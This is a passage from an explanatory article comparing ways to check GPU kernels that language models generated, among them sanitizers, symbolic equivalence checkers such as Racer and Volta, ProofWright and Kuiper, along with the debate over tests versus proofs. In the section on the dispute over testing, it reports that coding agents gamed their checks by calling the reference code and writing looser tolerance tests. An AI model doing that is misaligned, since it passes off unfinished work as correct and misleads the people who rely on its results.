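A harness could catch some of these 21 without a proof. If it fills free GPU memory with NaN before each run, the uninitialised sum comes out as NaN. If it puts known numbers on either side of the output array and checks them afterwards, it catches any write that lands there. PyTorch reserves large blocks of memory and allocates arrays from them, so a write past the end of one array can land in memory the program owns. This may be why the sanitizer missed three of the six stray writes.

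Data races are harder to test for. A race occurs when two threads access the same memory location, at least one of them writes to it, and nothing fixes the order. The result depends on timing, so a kernel can pass every test and still give a wrong answer later. Martínez and Sorensen's softmax kernel with the missing barrier passed KernelBench's test, but the sanitizer's race detector, Racecheck, flagged it. Racecheck covers only the shared memory within a block, and they also saw it report races in Nvidia's own fast matrix multiplication kernels, which suggests false alarms.

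*ProofWright* (Chatterjee, Zagieboylo and colleagues, 2025) reports a race that Racecheck missed in a kernel written by GPT-4.1. The kernel processes numbers in groups of four, and the first thread of each block handles any left over at the end. In the code printed in the paper, however, two blocks can reach the same leftover number only if each block has one or two threads, and both would then write the same value. At ordinary block sizes there is no race to detect. Requiring a proof that covers every block size would still rule out this kernel, even though it gives correct results in practice.

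### How symbolic equivalence checking works

Symbolic equivalence checking uses symbolic execution to get a formula for each output of both programs, then compares the formulas. Suppose the reference computes *x*² + 2*xy* + *y*², while the candidate first computes *t* = *x* + *y* and then returns *t*². The check has four steps:

1. Give each input a symbol, here *x* and *y*.
2. Run the reference. Each instruction builds a formula, and the output is *x*² + 2*xy* + *y*².
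3. Run the candidate on the same symbols. After the addition, *t* is *x* + *y*, so the output is (*x* + *y*)².
4. Subtract one output from the other and simplify. Expanding (*x* + *y*)² cancels every term and leaves 0.

The two programs therefore agree for all real numbers. If the candidate had returned *x*² + *y*², the difference would have been 2*xy*. The input *x* = *y* = 1 would then be a counterexample, because the difference there is 2.

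Racer does this for every element of a kernel's output. It works on PTX, the low-level instruction set to which both CUDA and Triton code compile. One known bug that it found again was in vLLM, in a kernel that rotates pairs of numbers. For a row of four, the kernel paired the first number with the third, while the model needed it paired with the second. With *c* and *s* as the cosine and sine of the angle, the first outputs are

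$$c\,x_0 - s\,x_2 \quad\text{and}\quad c\,x_0 - s\,x_1$$

and their difference is *s*(*x*<sub>1</sub> − *x*<sub>2</sub>). Setting *s* and *x*<sub>1</sub> to 1 and *x*<sub>2</sub> to 0 gives 1, so the kernels are not equivalent.

The same run exposes faults that don't appear in the output. Uninitialised memory gets its own symbols, so a result that depends on it contains a symbol that shouldn't be there. Racer also computes the address of every write and can report any write that falls outside its array. To detect races, it runs each thread as far as the next barrier and records what the thread reads and writes. It then reports any conflict between threads if no barrier determines which access comes first.

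Algebra software can't always determine whether a complicated formula equals 0. When it can't, Racer substitutes particular numbers and evaluates both formulas exactly, or within guaranteed bounds for functions such as exponentials. If this is inconclusive, it uses a constraint solver, which can find an input such as hardshrink's 0.5. Memory and race reports exposed 35 of the 82 bugs. Simplification alone exposed one more, substituting numbers exposed 36 and the solver exposed four. The developers found the last six by reading the code and formulas of kernels for which Racer's results were inconclusive.

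Substituting numbers is a form of testing, but it needs no tolerance because the arithmetic has no rounding error. Much of Racer's success at finding wrong outputs therefore comes from exact arithmetic, while the proofs allow it to declare a kernel correct.

A simple version of the method couldn't finish checking a softmax on four rows of 64 numbers within ten minutes. Racer saves time by reusing proofs. In matrix multiplication, for example, every output has the same formula with different variables, so one proof covers them all once Racer has checked that only the variables differ. For one attention kernel with 2,048 outputs, 16 proofs were enough, and the total time fell from 205 seconds to 17.

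### Limits of these proofs

Racer treats every floating-point operation as exact, so it would accept a softmax kernel that overflows because it never subtracts the row's maximum, or one that rounding errors make inaccurate. Mirage's test in modular arithmetic would also accept both.

Each proof also covers only one configuration. The softmax kernel with the wrong filler is equivalent to the reference at rows of four, and a proof would confirm this. At rows of three, the check would find the extra 1 in the sum. A proof replaces any number of tests of the array values, but it counts as only one test of the shape. If a tester draws 1,000 shapes at random and proves a kernel equivalent at each, then by the 3/*N* rule the kernel could still be wrong at up to 0.3% of shapes.

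Racer proved 1,698 of the 2,408 kernels (70.5%) equivalent in at least one configuration and found no sign of a bug in them in any other configuration. It could not execute another 499 (20.7%), for example because an address depended on the data or the threads synchronised in a way Racer doesn't model.

The proofs also depend on what Racer compared each kernel with. This was sometimes a simple reference that a language model drafted under the developers' direction, and sometimes the same kernel with different settings. A kernel that computes the same wrong function at both settings would pass the second kind of comparison.

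### Volta, ProofWright and Kuiper

Volta, described by Driscoll, Dubey and colleagues (2026), in *Equivalence Checking of ML GPU Kernels*, also runs PTX code on symbols and compares formulas over the real numbers. One of its examples is the softmax method in FlashAttention, which subtracts the largest value *M*. For a row of two numbers, the two formulas for the first output are

$$\frac{e^{x_1}}{e^{x_1}+e^{x_2}} \quad\text{and}\quad \frac{e^{x_1-M}}{e^{x_1-M}+e^{x_2-M}}$$

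Multiplying the top and bottom of the second by *e*<sup>*M*</sup> gives the first. Driscoll and colleagues prove that a procedure can always decide whether a sum is zero if each term is a polynomial multiplied by the exponential of another polynomial. Volta can therefore give an answer for many formulas where general algebra software might not.

Volta runs the threads in only one order. A theorem guarantees that if this run reveals no race or deadlock, every other order gives the same formulas. Driscoll and colleagues checked the key step of the theorem's proof with a proof assistant, a program that verifies each step of a mathematical argument. Volta took less than three minutes on each of their benchmarks, which included matrix multiplication, convolution and attention.

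Volta requires array sizes, memory addresses and branches to be known in advance, and it compares the two kernels block by block. When Racer's developers ran Volta on their set of 82 bugs, it caught nine. In 41 cases, it stopped at an instruction it didn't support. The comparison favours Racer because the set contains only bugs that Racer helped find.

ProofWright starts from ordinary CUDA code and has a language model add annotations, such as which thread may write to which memory location. A separate program, VerCors, then tries to prove that the code satisfies them. Chatterjee and colleagues used ProofWright on kernels that Claude Sonnet 4 had written for KernelBench's 100 single-operation tasks. ProofWright proved that 74 make no invalid memory accesses and have no data races. For 17 others, the prover behaved erratically. In one correct kernel, for example, it failed on a sum but succeeded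 when the team removed two of the terms.

These guarantees hold only when the caller meets the conditions in the annotations, which may include a fixed number of threads per block. A proof whose conditions can never be met guarantees nothing, so the team ran basic checks for such conditions.

ProofWright proved only 14 kernels equivalent to their PyTorch references, all simple ones in which each thread computes one output. In each proof, a proof assistant shows that two mathematical definitions agree, and VerCors shows that the code matches an annotation. A language model translates the definition into the annotation, and the team checked its translations by hand.

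An example printed by Chatterjee and colleagues shows how easily this step can go wrong. ReLU is defined as (*x* + |*x*|)/2, but the annotation and the code both have *x* + |*x*|/2, which gives 3 instead of 2 when *x* is 2. This may be only a printing mistake. But that code could pass verification in VerCors because it matches the annotation, while it would fail an ordinary test on any non-zero number.

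Kuiper is a framework for writing GPU kernels and their proofs together in the language F★, then translating the kernels to CUDA. Martínez and Sorensen used Claude models to write verified Kuiper kernels for all 100 single-operation tasks. A single Kuiper proof can cover every matrix size and memory layout, so it could rule out a fault like the wrong filler in softmax.

For 14 tasks, the proofs guarantee the exact floating-point output, though the paper's appendix marks 22 as exact. For the rest, they show that the kernel computes the right formula if rounding is ignored, but they don't bound the rounding error. The kernels also pass KernelBench's tests, but most are slower than they could be, and they can't yet match hand-tuned CUDA.

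| Project | What it proves | Sizes covered by one proof | What the user still has to trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Racer | Same formula over the real numbers | One configuration | Its model of PTX, its algebra and solver software, and the reference |
| Volta | Same formula, with no races or deadlocks | One configuration | Its implementation and the reference |
| ProofWright | Memory and thread safety for 74 kernels, equivalence for 14 | Those its annotations allow | VerCors, the proof assistant and the hand-checked translations |
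| Kuiper kernels | Safety and the right formula for 100 tasks | Those the specification allows | The F★ verifier, the translation to CUDA and the specification |

All four also rely on Nvidia's software to turn PTX or CUDA into machine code correctly. Martínez and Sorensen write that Kuiper relies on a few technical lemmas they assumed without proof, and on small unverified pieces of CPU code that call the kernels.

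The specification matters as much as the proof. Readers can see from the specification for Kuiper's mean-squared-error kernel that it overwrites its array of predictions, which PyTorch's version leaves unchanged. A program that needed the predictions again would read the wrong values unless it had copied the array first.

### The falling cost of proof

Until recently, proofs of real software were too expensive for most projects. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) gives the example of the seL4 operating system kernel, which took 20 person-years to verify. In October 2026, Anthropic and the verification company Theorem reported that Claude had proved security properties of the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries. According to Smith's *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs* (2026), the proofs run to 180 million lines.

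Claude started from the libraries' existing fuzz tests and turned each into a mathematical statement. Passing a fuzz test shows that the program didn't crash on the inputs tried, while a proof of the statement covers all inputs that meet its conditions. РБК-Украина's *Скрытые ошибки в ПО*, a news report on the project, describes one bug the work uncovered in an image decoder. Triggering it takes an input of about 64 megabytes and more than two gigabytes of memory, so ordinary fuzzing was unlikely to find it.

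A language model's mistakes matter less in a proof than in most other work, because the proof checker, a small program that is itself verified, rejects any invalid proof and the model has to try again (Kleppmann, 2025, *Prediction*).

These results don't transfer directly to GPU kernels, because the programs were single-threaded and the proofs rule out crashes but don't show that the output is right. ProofWright took about three minutes per kernel on average. Most Kuiper kernels needed 60 to 150 lines once the shared components existed, but building those components was most of the work and needed human guidance.

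### The dispute over testing

Martínez and Sorensen call testing "hopelessly inadequate" for generated kernels. Their case is strongest when a kernel comes from a search, because a candidate can exploit any difference between the tests and the real requirement. Harder tests reduce that difference but don't eliminate it. KernelBench's developers have acknowledged that new exploits keep appearing after they block the old ones.

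A sound proof guarantees that the accepted code meets its specification on every input, even if the search submitted a million candidates and received every error message in full. The tester therefore doesn't need to count candidates or limit leakage. The proof also rules out a fault that someone has hidden behind a single secret input. Users of these kernels can share one verifier and review short specifications instead of choosing new test inputs and tolerances for every task.

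*AI coding benchmarks need proofs not just tests* also argues that coding benchmarks in general need proofs as well as tests. It adds that proving that code violates its specification gives a definite counterexample.

A search can also exploit a weak specification or a bug in the verifier. Martínez and Sorensen's agents submitted programs that just called the PyTorch reference, and wrote their own correctness tests with looser tolerances. The team had to forbid both in writing, scan the proofs for commands that skip a step, and review every solution by hand.

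The best argument for improving tests is that they run the real program on the real hardware, with its actual rounding. A single test on a row of 100s would reject a softmax that overflows on that row, but none of the four projects would reject it just for overflowing. Tests also work on nearly any candidate, whereas Racer couldn't execute a fifth of its kernels and ProofWright proved equivalence for 14 in 100. A verified kernel is also no use as an optimisation if it is slower than the reference.

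Many of the known gaps in tests are also easy to close. Of Racer's 82 bugs, 40 needed only a comparison at the right configuration, and filling memory with NaN or varying *ε* would expose others. Testers can borrow ideas from proof too. The company Theorem, for example, has a method that uses a program's structure to choose tests. In *Systematically generating tests that would have caught Anthropic's top‑K bug*, it says that the computing needed grows with the logarithm of a bug's rarity. Finding a bug a thousand times rarer would then take a fixed amount of extra computing, whereas random testing would need a thousand times as many inputs.

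Reasoning about code can also lead to better tests. Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s AI bug tests uncover previously undisclosed flaws* (2026) describes an experiment on 21 known bugs in which a model had to supply an input that made the faulty and repaired versions behave differently. When the model received only the source code, it found 11 bugs by reviewing the code, eight by attempting informal proofs and none by fuzzing. When it also received the rule that each bug violated, it found 20 by review, 21 by informal proof and one by fuzzing. Some of these bugs may have been in the model's training data, since newer models could recall most of the older bugs without seeing the code. Every success produced an ordinary test input, which a harness could run without relying on the model's reasoning.

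Much of the disagreement is about what kinds of fault a candidate might contain. If the faults are accidental, varied tests will find most of them and can put an upper bound on how often the rest occur in ordinary use. If someone may have planted a fault, or a search has had many chances to find a gap in the tests, a low average failure rate gives little assurance and the case for proof is much stronger.

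Both proof projects that worked with language models also use tests. Chatterjee and colleagues propose running ProofWright late in a search, on candidates that have already passed tests. Martínez and Sorensen had their agents test each kernel before trying to prove it correct. One matrix–vector kernel failed KernelBench's test because of its rounding error and was then switched to Kahan summation. Both versions satisfied the same specification, so only the test detected the difference.
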